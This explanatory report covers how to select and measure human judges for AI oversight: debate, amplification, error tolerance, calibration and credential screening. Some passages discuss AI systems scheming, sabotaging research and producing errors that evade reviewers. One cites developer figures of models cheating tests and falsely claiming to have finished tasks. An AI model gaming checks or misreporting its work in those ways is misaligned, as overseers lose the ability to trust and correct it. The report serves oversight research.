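# Identifying people whose judgement can be trusted to oversee AI

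## Why overseeing AI needs people whose judgement can be trusted

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces so that its developers can correct bad behaviour during training and catch it afterwards. Much of this depends on people's verdicts. For example, someone reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one, and the developers then adjust the system to give more answers like it. In this report, a judge is anyone whose verdict on an AI output, or on arguments about it, helps to train the system or to approve or reject the output.

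People struggle to judge an AI system's work when the system knows more than they do. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) concerns systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The usual strategy is to turn one hard judgement into several easier ones. But somebody still has to make the easier ones, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". Overseeing AI therefore requires deciding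 who should make these judgements and working out how to tell beforehand whether they are good at it.

### Where the human verdict enters

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, imagine a personal assistant that helps people decide where to go on holiday. Suppose a user asks in January where to go, and the assistant answers "Bali".

The simplest check is direct rating, in which a judge picks the better of two answers, such as "Bali" and "Alaska". Developers collect many such picks and train the system on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each pick is a single verdict on the whole question, so its quality is limited by what the judge knows. A judge who has never thought about passports will pick Bali for the sunshine, and the system will learn from that pick even if the traveller has no passport.

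In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. For example, Red argues that a traveller should go to Alaska, and Blue argues for Bali. Red objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Blue replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Red has no answer, so the judge picks Bali. The judge has not compared the two places, only ruled on a small dispute about passports, which a person can look up. Irving and Askell explain that this can still settle the larger question, because if Red is good at predicting which arguments win, it will open with the most promising one. When that fails, its objections about heat, jet lag and cost would presumably have failed too. The game is zero-sum (one side's win is the other's loss), and they hypothesise that optimal play produces true and useful answers. The inference doesn't hold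 when the debaters are poor, because if Red picks its objections at random, its loss is little evidence that Blue's answer is better.

Amplification extends a person's judgement by splitting a question up, or by having other people or AI systems assist that person or predict their answers. Here the judge splits the holiday question into whether the passport will arrive in time, which place is pleasant in January, and what each trip costs. Assistants answer the parts, the judge combines the answers, and the developers train a model to give the combined answer directly. That model can then assist the judge with harder questions. The process relies on human verdicts when the judge chooses the parts, when a part needs a judgement call, and when the judge weighs the answers at the end. Small error rates add up. If the final answer needs ten correct sub-verdicts, and a judge gets each one right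 95% of the time independently of the others, all ten are right about 60% of the time. At 99%, the figure is about 90%.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, object that current proposals assume a single person who can judge every part clearly and correctly. One of their examples is the question of how far an experiment on a specially built model bears on whether a new AI system is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Experts may well disagree about the answer. They argue that splitting a question into parts still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. How far that holds for AI safety research is an open question.

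*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human judge as a function H: X → ΔY. For each question in X, H returns a probability distribution over the possible answers in Y, because the same person may answer differently on another day. An oversight procedure M calls H wherever it needs a human verdict, and the goal is to show that M(H) is safe. M can handle random error in H by sampling often enough for the noise to average out. Systematic errors, which a judge or a whole group of judges makes repeatedly in the same direction, do not average out, and repeated sampling makes the wrong answer look better supported.

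### Judges above and below a threshold

Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier that can make a judge's verdict better or worse. Suppose the holiday judge has an unthinking dislike of long flights. If the judge gives it up once Blue points it out, the verdict will be fairer than the one the judge would have reached alone. Such a judge can also follow an argument they could not have invented, and check its facts once someone shows them where to look. Now suppose the judge instead enjoys hearing the dislike confirmed. This judge might do better without a debate, because Red's best strategy is to confirm the dislike, using bad evidence if necessary, and training, which rewards whatever wins, will push Red towards that strategy.

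If that picture is right, debate would work with judges above some level of ability and fail with judges below it. Such a change can be abrupt, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows for majority votes among independent voters. Irving and Askell cite the theorem in connection with teams of judges. When 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but when each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. For voting, one can prove that the threshold is exactly one half.

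Irving and Askell have no such proof for debate, and they call their model "only intuition". The region between failure and success could be very wide, so that better judges would bring gradual gains with no clear point at which debate becomes safe. Or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If there is a threshold, Irving and Askell do not know which side of it people are on. One of their informal trials suggests that picking clever people may not be enough. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. So the threshold, if it exists, probably depends partly on the format.

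AI help seems able to either improve or worsen people's judgement outside debate too. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered test questions better than either the people or the assistant did alone. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, using newer models and tasks closer to real oversight work, and their results were less encouraging. On questions that the model got wrong, panels of three unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for panels whose members saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy hardly differed (62.5% unaided, 61.7% with the candidates), even though the panels that saw the candidates corrected fewer of the model's errors, which is what human overseers are needed for. The comparison is observational, and Shi and colleagues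 do not claim that the assistance caused the drop.

Another reason to want judges well above any threshold is that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining mistakes therefore concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them. A judge who spots 95% of errors in ordinary work may do much worse against a system trained on that judge's own verdicts.

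### From superforecasters to superjudges

If some people judge better than others, one could look for the best judges. Irving and Askell take this idea from forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and better than many professionals. These superforecasters, originally the most accurate 2% of the project's forecasters, stayed accurate for years, whereas a lucky streak would have faded. Their skill came from particular methods and habits of thought, and it improved with practice and teamwork. Even brief training in probability still helped ordinary forecasters a year or two later. Irving and Askell write that, in the best case, a similar programme would find, train or assemble "superjudges", and one could be confident that debates they judged would produce aligned behaviour.

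Irving and Askell acknowledge a weakness in the analogy with forecasting. Forecasting questions have a ground truth, meaning a correct answer or actual outcome that is known independently of the person being tested. After an election, for example, anyone can look up who won. Debate is meant for questions without such a ground truth, because developers could otherwise train on the answers directly and would not need judges. They therefore propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not, then working up to complex and value-laden ones.

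One could try to identify good judges by comparing each person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or recognised experts. Irving and Askell do not assume that a good way to filter judges exists, and they warn that filtering may bias which judges are chosen. They also do not equate good judgement with expertise, because there is evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

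A person who sees through bad arguments about travel may not see through bad arguments about software. Knowledge often fails to transfer between domains, but Irving and Askell think that skill in evaluating arguments might. They need this skill to transfer because highly capable AI debaters will raise questions and arguments on which nobody has tested the judge.

The hardest requirement is that the filter work without ground truth. Experimenters would still need ground truth once, to test whether the filter picks the right people. They would then rely on the filter for questions that have no answer key, which assumes a transfer across domains that is in doubt. If most judges share a systematic error, a filter based on agreement will favour them and discard anyone who is right.

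### Competence and honesty

So far "good judge" has meant a competent one, who gets the answer right. Trust also requires honesty, which here means reporting that answer without fear, favour or manipulation. The holiday judge may know that the passport will come too late and still vote for Bali. A hotel there may pay a commission, the judge's employer may have made it plain that it wants the assistant on sale this week, or someone with an interest in the verdict may have spent months winning the judge over.

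Competence and honesty should be considered separately because they need different tests and different remedies. An exam on old questions can show competence but shows almost nothing about honesty, since nobody has a stake in the answers. Better training doesn't help a judge who is afraid to answer honestly, and even a judge with complete job security can be wrong. Averaging over many judges doesn't fix this if they all depend on the same employer, because a shared incentive produces systematic error just as a shared bias does. AISI lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as reasons why raters might introduce systematic error into training, and a perfectly honest person could have all of them.

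### Measuring a judge

A test of judges can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is how far the test ranks people the same way when someone repeats it. Validity is how far a score predicts performance on the task people are being chosen for. A spelling test would probably be reliable, because it would put the holiday judges in much the same order every week, but it would be nearly useless for finding out who notices a false claim about passports. A test cannot be valid without being reliable, because rankings that change every week cannot predict much.

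Judges can also give probabilities instead of plain verdicts, and then there are two more properties to look at. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that of the things a judge calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that turn out false. The Brier score takes in both. It is the squared gap between a stated probability p and the outcome o (1 if true, 0 if false), averaged over N questions:

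Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose the debaters make four claims about Bali, two true and two false. Ana gives each claim a 50% chance of being true. Ben gives the true claims 90% and 80%, and the false ones 30% and 10%.

- Ana: (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) / 4 = 0.25
- Ben: (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.0375

Ana is perfectly calibrated, since half of her 50% claims are true, but she gives no hint which ones to believe. A third judge, Cara, gives both true claims 60% and both false ones 40%. She discriminates as well as Ben does, because each true claim ranks above each false one, but her numbers are too timid and she scores 0.16. Someone who was certain and wrong every time would score 1. (Some papers also add the squared gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score.)

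Shi and colleagues tried to use confidence to decide whether to trust a human or an AI answer. Rescaling the AI models' stated confidence improved its calibration overall but did not necessarily improve its discrimination, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two AI models' stated confidence reached 0.73 and 0.68, and agreement among the human raters reached 0.64. Discrimination seems harder to find in a judge than calibration, because a formula can correct underconfidence like Cara's, given enough questions with known answers, but can't recover a distinction that Ana never made in her answers.

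### The question in AISI's current research agenda

AISI credits Irving and Askell with the initial thinking behind its work on systematic human error, which it treats as a mechanism design problem. The raters know less than the model they are rating, and the task is to arrange their judgements so that training still pushes the model towards good outputs. AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it straight away. Its eight subproblems include weighting verdicts by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting them talk first, giving them more time, and having one copy of a model point out flaws in another's argument. The closest the list comes to selecting raters is giving less weight to those who are poorly calibrated. It does not cover whom to recruit or whether a good judge in one domain is also a good judge in another.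 A separate strand deals with human auditors who watch for sabotage by AI systems, where nearly everything they see is harmless and attention is hard to sustain.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues published by AISI, calls the cognitive and social properties of these human judgements "strikingly under-examined". The bottlenecks it lists include limited attention, biased judgement and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's own expertise. AISI's international fund for alignment research in general, *The Alignment Project*, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, though AISI thinks a similar programme unlikely in 2026. Some of the people involved in this work have moved to new organisations. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team had helped to form a nonprofit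 called Sequent, and 80,000 Hours introduces Irving as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, which works on the alignment of superintelligence.

The most sceptical view of judge selection also comes from inside the institute, from Bowkis and three colleagues, who were all at AISI when they wrote. They discuss hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example of a whole field being wrong together is physicists' long belief in a luminiferous aether. Experiments eventually exposed that mistake, whereas an over-optimistic verdict on an advanced AI system could lead to its release before anyone finds the error. They expect careful selection and training of judges to help but not to be enough, because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They think more sophisticated oversight protocols may be necessary,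 and acknowledge that these would still leave some judgement calls to people.

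## Setting the standard a judge must meet

A standard for trustworthy judges must specify how often they may be wrong, and about what. Developers need to decide what the verdicts are for before they can test candidates against it. Someone who labels training data makes thousands of decisions, no single one of which matters much, while someone who decides whether to release a system makes one decision that may be impossible to reverse. For each use, the standard depends on which mistakes do more harm and how many of them the oversight method can tolerate.

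### Missed errors and false alarms

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong. A judge flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All outputs | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are correct, or about 27%. This can happen even with a careful judge, because there are 49 times as many good outputs as wrong ones, so even a low error rate on the good ones produces most of the flags. The judge is still useful, because only 0.2% of the outputs that pass are wrong, compared with 2% of the original batch.

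Overall accuracy would be a bad standard here. This judge is right on 94.9% of the 1,000 outputs, but someone who passed every output unread would be right on 98%. A usable standard needs at least two numbers, as in "catch 90% of wrong outputs and flag no more than 5% of good ones".

A judge can catch more errors by flagging anything that looks slightly doubtful, but this also raises more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. *Can we trust the judge?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes modelling debate judges in this way. In the simplest version of the theory, the judge above could raise the catch rate to 95% by flagging more readily, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 10%. The judge would then miss one error instead of two, and raise 98 false alarms instead of 49.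 The change is worth making only if a missed error does more harm than 49 false alarms. If a second reader needs ten minutes to clear each false alarm, the extra 49 would take about eight hours. That is time well spent if the error is a false claim that a new AI system is safe, but not if it is a bad holiday tip. In training, each false alarm also penalises the system for good work.

### How much error the method can absorb

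How many missed errors are tolerable depends on how much harm they can do together. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained through debate is safe. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The argument requires an upper limit, ε, on the fraction of cases in which the agent makes a mistake, and an estimate, Z, of how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that every mistake does as much harm as a hostile agent could have made it do.

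Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.2%, so it makes two mistakes in an average run. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and the mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 22,000. With an error rate of 2%, ten or more mistakes are almost certain. If a single bad action is enough, the chance of at least one in a run is about 86% even at an error rate of 0.2%, and getting it below 1% would take an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. Buhl and colleagues say their argument works only in low-stakes settings, where harm takes many bad actions, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in such settings.

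Here ε is the error rate of the trained agent, and it doesn't translate directly into an error rate for the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out during training, so they need a limit only on systematic error. They suggest estimating it with trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where the correct answers are known, but warn that the results might not carry over to other subjects. They also list how low the systematic error must be as an unsolved problem. Repeating a check helps less when the judge tends to overlook the same errors each time. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1% if the misses are independent, but 10% if both miss the same errors.

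### What training does to a judge's catch rate

The judge's 90% catch rate applies to the mistakes the system was making at the time of the test. Training on this judge's verdicts shifts the system towards the kinds of mistake the judge misses, because it penalises the 18 mistakes the judge caught and rewards the 2 it missed.

Suppose that after training the system still gets 20 outputs in 1,000 wrong, but 19 of them are now of a kind the judge misses. The judge flags the other one, along with 49 good outputs as before, and passes 950. The number of wrong outputs that pass has risen from 2 to 19, and the catch rate has fallen from 90% to 5%, even though the judge is as skilled as before. The system nevertheless appears to have improved, because the pass rate has risen from 93.3% to 95%. Anyone relying on the original test would think the system much safer than it is.

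Real training might also reduce the total number of mistakes, perhaps by a lot. Bowkis and colleagues derive the shift from how training on human approval works and don't measure its size, but they think continued training could make the remaining mistakes harder and harder to spot. A requirement such as "catch 90% of wrong outputs" should therefore specify the system and its stage of training.

### Designing for errors in unknown places

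*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that judges will make mistakes and that nobody knows where. Suppose developers have a procedure N that would give safe answers if the human judge, H, made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but real people make too many errors for N to be safe. The paper proposes assuming some limit on human error, then changing the debate rules or building a more robust procedure out of N, so that the result is safe whenever the limit holds.

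The suggested limit, Claim G, is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions x drawn from a distribution μ. (Here ε is the judge's error rate, whereas Buhl and colleagues use ε for the agent's.) Claim G covers only errors whose location is unknown. If developers already know that people go wrong on some topic, they can hopefully deal with those errors in other ways.

Alice, an AI debater, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions on which to overrule the human. Formally, he picks a classifier R that gives 1 for each question he rejects and 0 for all others. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the human, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes. His only constraint is that the rejected questions make up no more than ε of the distribution:

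Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

If people are wrong on at most ε of the questions, the questions they get wrong form one of the sets that Bob could have rejected. An argument that holds even when Bob rejects the most damaging set will therefore also hold despite the actual human errors. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists.

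Suppose Alice is arguing for the holiday in Bali, and her whole case depends on the judge deciding that an expedited passport will arrive in time. Bob rejects that question and wins. If Alice can also show that the traveller has a second valid passport, Bob has to reject that question too. Alice can win once her reasons draw on more kinds of question than Bob is allowed to reject.

The choice of μ matters a lot. It could be the distribution of questions that people normally receive, or the distribution that trained debaters produce when they play to win. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. If debaters have learned to steer half of their questions into that 1%, people will be wrong on half of the questions those debaters ask. A judge's good record on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence about how they will do in a debate. Developers can find out what trained debaters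 ask by watching them, but they still have to assume that people answer those questions correctly.

A list of everything Bob rejects would also be far too long to write down, so the post suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question, and he returns to the same saved state after each answer, so his answers stay consistent. Sampling questions from μ then shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and the post has no fix for this yet. It also doesn't establish what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, as real AI systems do.

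### Can anyone measure ε?

In the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asks how anyone would set ε. The post calls for assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions a judge would face have no ground truth to compare the answers with. Even where ground truth exists, testers need about 300 correct answers in a row, on questions drawn from the right distribution, to be 95% confident that a judge is wrong on less than 1% of questions.

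Irving offers two partial answers. The first is to compare an ordinary judge with a team that has more expertise and time, which can sometimes get more accurate answers. This gives "some purchase on ε" if μ is known. It would reveal mistakes due to haste or ignorance, but presumably not mistakes the team makes too. The second is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He concedes that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest amount of human error the method can tolerate while staying useful, but people may make more errors than that.

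Dai also doubts that many questions have arguments that can survive Bob's rejections. He imagines replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, and μ is spread evenly over all programs. The questions relevant to that program could be such a tiny share of μ that Bob can reject them all, leaving Alice with nothing to argue from. Dai is unsure how relevant the analogy is, and Irving's reply doesn't address it. Measuring Bob's allowance against the questions in a single debate would avoid this problem, but Claim G would then have to hold in each debate separately, which is a much stronger assumption about people.

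Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thinks the theory of human error needs to be much more complex. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and their error rate also depends on their skills and the task. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, but manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. If he is right, a single ε per judge is too crude, and a standard should also state the conditions under which the judge works, because someone who meets it at the start of a shift may no longer meet it two hours later.

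### Alignment research as the hard case

Bowkis and colleagues argue that hard-to-supervise tasks occur throughout alignment research. Researchers can't safely put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as its performance on honesty tests, and judge how much this reveals about the behaviour they care about. Even work that looks routine, such as an automated search for bad behaviour, requires someone or something to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results.

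Someone also has to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is not scheming, all of which share an assumption about how AI agents work. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks that scheming is as likely as not, and that each paper doubles the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and the papers are therefore worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%. A reviewer who overlooked the shared assumption could assess every paper correctly and still underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of 50. A test that scores verdicts on single outputs would not reveal this error.

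People make such mistakes in their own research as well. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why mistakes in AI-generated research may be harder for reviewers to catch:

- Training on human approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss.
- AI agents can make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so give away the purpose of the test to the model that is taking it.
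- Solutions for very advanced systems may rest on arguments that people are unable to follow.
- AI agents share weights (the numbers that training sets), data and training methods, so their outputs may be more correlated than those of separate human researchers.

They also mention the volume of AI research, which could pressure reviewers to read quickly. They cite figures published by the models' developers as evidence that current models make mistakes on hard tasks. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can misrepresent their work, but they cover only mistakes that people caught, so they don't measure how many mistakes reviewers miss.

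### Better judges or more tolerant methods

Developers can respond to human error by looking for better judges or by designing methods that work with ordinary ones. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue for the second approach in *How to Avoid Debate*. They point out that human judgement is error-prone, so an answer that a few changed verdicts could overturn is not very meaningful. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human verdicts change. Some restriction like this is unavoidable, because if an answer depends on every verdict being right, a checker has to check them all.

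Robustness makes spot checks possible. Suppose an AI system reports a final answer along with the human verdicts that supposedly support it. If the answer is false, more than a fraction ε of those verdicts must also be false. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a random sample of about 1/ε verdicts therefore has a good chance of including a false one. With ε at 1%, 100 checks would find a false verdict at least 63% of the time, and 300 checks at least 95%. In a preliminary experiment, Guan and colleagues needed a median of about 76 checks for computations that consulted the judge up to 67 million times. The judge was a program that classifies handwritten digits, so the experiment tests efficiency and has little bearing on human error.

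*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds the same principle into debate. Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is sound because most of the 99 published papers on it support it. If she claims 66 supporting papers when there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support the method, and Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of those at random. If she claims only 50, a single miscounted paper could decide the matter, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can instead point out that the argument is too sensitive to single errors, and Alice loses.

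The rule also offers some protection against the judge's mistakes. A true count of 66 would still be a majority after 16 mistaken rejections, but a true count of 50 would lose its majority after one. However, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of this kind treat human judgements as correct by definition. They guard against an AI system that misreports what the judge would say. If the judge has a bias that affects 20 of the 99 papers, the method can give the wrong answer even when the AI system reports the judge's views accurately. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or taking a majority among several people, though a majority helps only to the extent that those people's errors differ.

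Developers can also use ordinary judges without making the method itself tolerant of their mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling what evaluators wrongly believe about an AI system's behaviour, so that developers can interpret their feedback correctly. This requires knowing a lot about the evaluators' mistakes.

Judges who make fewer mistakes let the same method settle more questions, because it needs a smaller margin for error. A method with a wide margin has to give up on true claims whose support is narrow. In the version of debate that Buhl and colleagues use, questions about such claims get no answer, which is safe but not useful. And if debate only works with judges above some threshold of ability, no margin will make up for judges who fall below it.

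Experiments suggest that the judge matters even when the method stays the same. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people and AI models judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier successes of simple oversight methods and found that the human evaluators had probably contributed by knowing things the models did not.

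That finding counts against relying on selection as well, because the evaluators' advantage shrinks as models learn more. Better methods have the same problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

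In practice, each approach needs the other. The design determines how much human error is tolerable, and somebody then has to show that the chosen judges stay within that limit. Buhl and colleagues hope to improve human input both by finding the right number and type of judges and by letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. Li and colleagues also prove that, for the class of problems they study, no protocol that uses only the judge's verdicts can need substantially fewer steps than theirs. They conclude that further progress will require assumptions about the structure of human judgement. Anyone who makes such assumptions will have to test them on actual judges.

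## Screening by credentials, reputation and interests

The person choosing judges often knows less about the subject than the candidates do. A manager at an AI company who needs someone to check a model's answers about organic chemistry may know little chemistry. The manager can still read the candidates' CVs, ask other chemists about them and find out who pays them. These checks take little effort, and employers already use them for most jobs.

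In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He defines an expert as someone who holds a large body of true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. A person can have a reputation for expertise without meeting this definition. Goldman also allows for a weaker sense of the word, in which an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it. An expert in this sense would sound well read in an interview but might be wrong about the main questions in the field.

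Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on, so can't simply check the experts' answers. Goldman considers five other sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, describes the same problem in hiring. An employer who can't program can't tell good code from bad by looking at it, because much of the difference shows up later, in how hard the code is to maintain and extend. Offering more money doesn't solve this. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth writes that some people probably know which orders from a president would efficiently raise GDP, but that the president can't tell them from the millions who wrongly claim to know. Suppose 1 in 100 applicants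 for a judging job is good, and the employer can't tell which. A higher salary may double the number of applicants, but if the mix stays the same, a random pick still has only a 1% chance of being good. Clear feedback does help. Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox, had one chance to pick a treatment and no data from earlier tests. Clinical trials later let people who knew no medicine see which treatments worked.

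### Arguments, agreement and credentials

Candidates can explain their reasoning, but Goldman points out that most of their premises will be esoteric, meaning that a novice can't check whether they are true. A chemist may tell a manager that a reaction fails because an intermediate compound is unstable. The manager doesn't know whether the compound is unstable, or whether that would make the reaction fail.

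The manager can, however, watch two chemists argue. Goldman thinks that if one rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. He trusts speed and smoothness much less, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can have both without knowing the subject. Another possible sign is that experts spend time correcting popular misconceptions, while people selling a false remedy have little reason to correct the ones their customers believe. All these signs lose value once candidates know about them, because a candidate can rehearse rebuttals or read them off a chatbot during a remote interview.

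Counting how many experts agree seems safer, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose a reviewer, X, endorses 80% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, and that a certain proof is initially as likely to be correct as not. If X endorses it, the chance that it is correct rises to 80%. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to work out what a second endorsement, from Y, should add. It multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by this factor:

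P(Y endorses | X endorses, proof correct) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, proof wrong)

If Y is as good as X and reviews the proof independently, the factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the chance rises to about 94%. If Y endorses whatever X endorses, both probabilities are 1, so the chance stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if Y follows X only some of the time but is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. If Y reads X's review critically, and joins X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, the factor is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the chance rises to about 86%.

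Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group whose members copy one another. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A copied opinion could still count for something if the person copying it chose carefully whom to copy, since that choice would be evidence that the original expert is reliable. Someone hiring judges should still ask how the referees formed their opinions, because five warm references from one laboratory may all repeat its director's opinion.

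Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners award a chemistry degree when they judge that a student has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider fundamental. A degree is therefore good evidence of knowledge if the examiners are right, but if they share a mistake, their best students will have learned it too. For example, a physicist who qualified in 1880 would probably have believed in the aether. Goldman also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals is very much in doubt, even though their profession highly values credentials.

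If experts choose whom to trust, the choice still depends on whether the experts themselves are right. A scientist can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, which a novice can't do. But a scientist who is wrong about something will tend to underrate colleagues who are right about it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, because anyone can later check some claims that only experts can assess in advance. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. He adds that if someone has a proven record, the people they train or vouch for probably have some of the same skill. This gives credentials a firmer basis than agreement alone, provided that somebody at the start of the chain made claims that others could check. But often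 the records don't exist or the novice can't get them. A juror, for instance, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical. It agrees that novices have very little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but doubts that they can reliably reach a better justified judgement by assessing the people involved.

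### How well credentials predict accuracy

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, collected 89 correlations between forecasters' performance and possible predictors of it from 16 manuscripts. They also tested some of the same predictors on 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. A correlation of 0 means that a measure doesn't help predict performance, and 1 or −1 means that it predicts performance perfectly. The table below shows correlations with the size of people's errors, so a negative number means that people with more of the credential tended to be more accurate.

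| Measure | Forecasters | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Education level | Volunteers in a forecasting competition | −0.13 |
| Education level | Online workers in the same competition | −0.03 |
| Advanced degree | Good Judgment Project | 0.01 |
| h-index | Life sciences, one study | 0.00 |
| h-index | Life sciences, another study | −0.15 |
| Having worked on the clinical trial in question | Physicians | 0.09 |
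| Self-rated expertise | Good Judgment Project | 0.00 |

The h-index measures how many papers a researcher has published and how often others cite them. Even the strongest correlation in the table, −0.15, is small. If h-index and forecasting score both follow a normal distribution, choosing the researcher with the higher h-index from a random pair would identify the better forecaster about 55% of the time. Physicians who had worked on a trial were, if anything, slightly worse than outside observers at predicting its results, although the difference could be due to chance.

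Self-rated expertise is a reliable measure but not a valid one. People in the Good Judgment Project who rated themselves highly on one set of questions also did so on another (a correlation of 0.97), but their ratings were unrelated to their accuracy.

Fame may be worse than useless as a criterion for choosing overseers. In Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which Atanasov and Himmelstein include, experts who more often advised policymakers, consulted for government or business, and were contacted by journalists tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). Attention may make people overconfident, or journalists may prefer guests who sound certain. An employer who recruits well-known people should expect some of them to overstate how sure they are.

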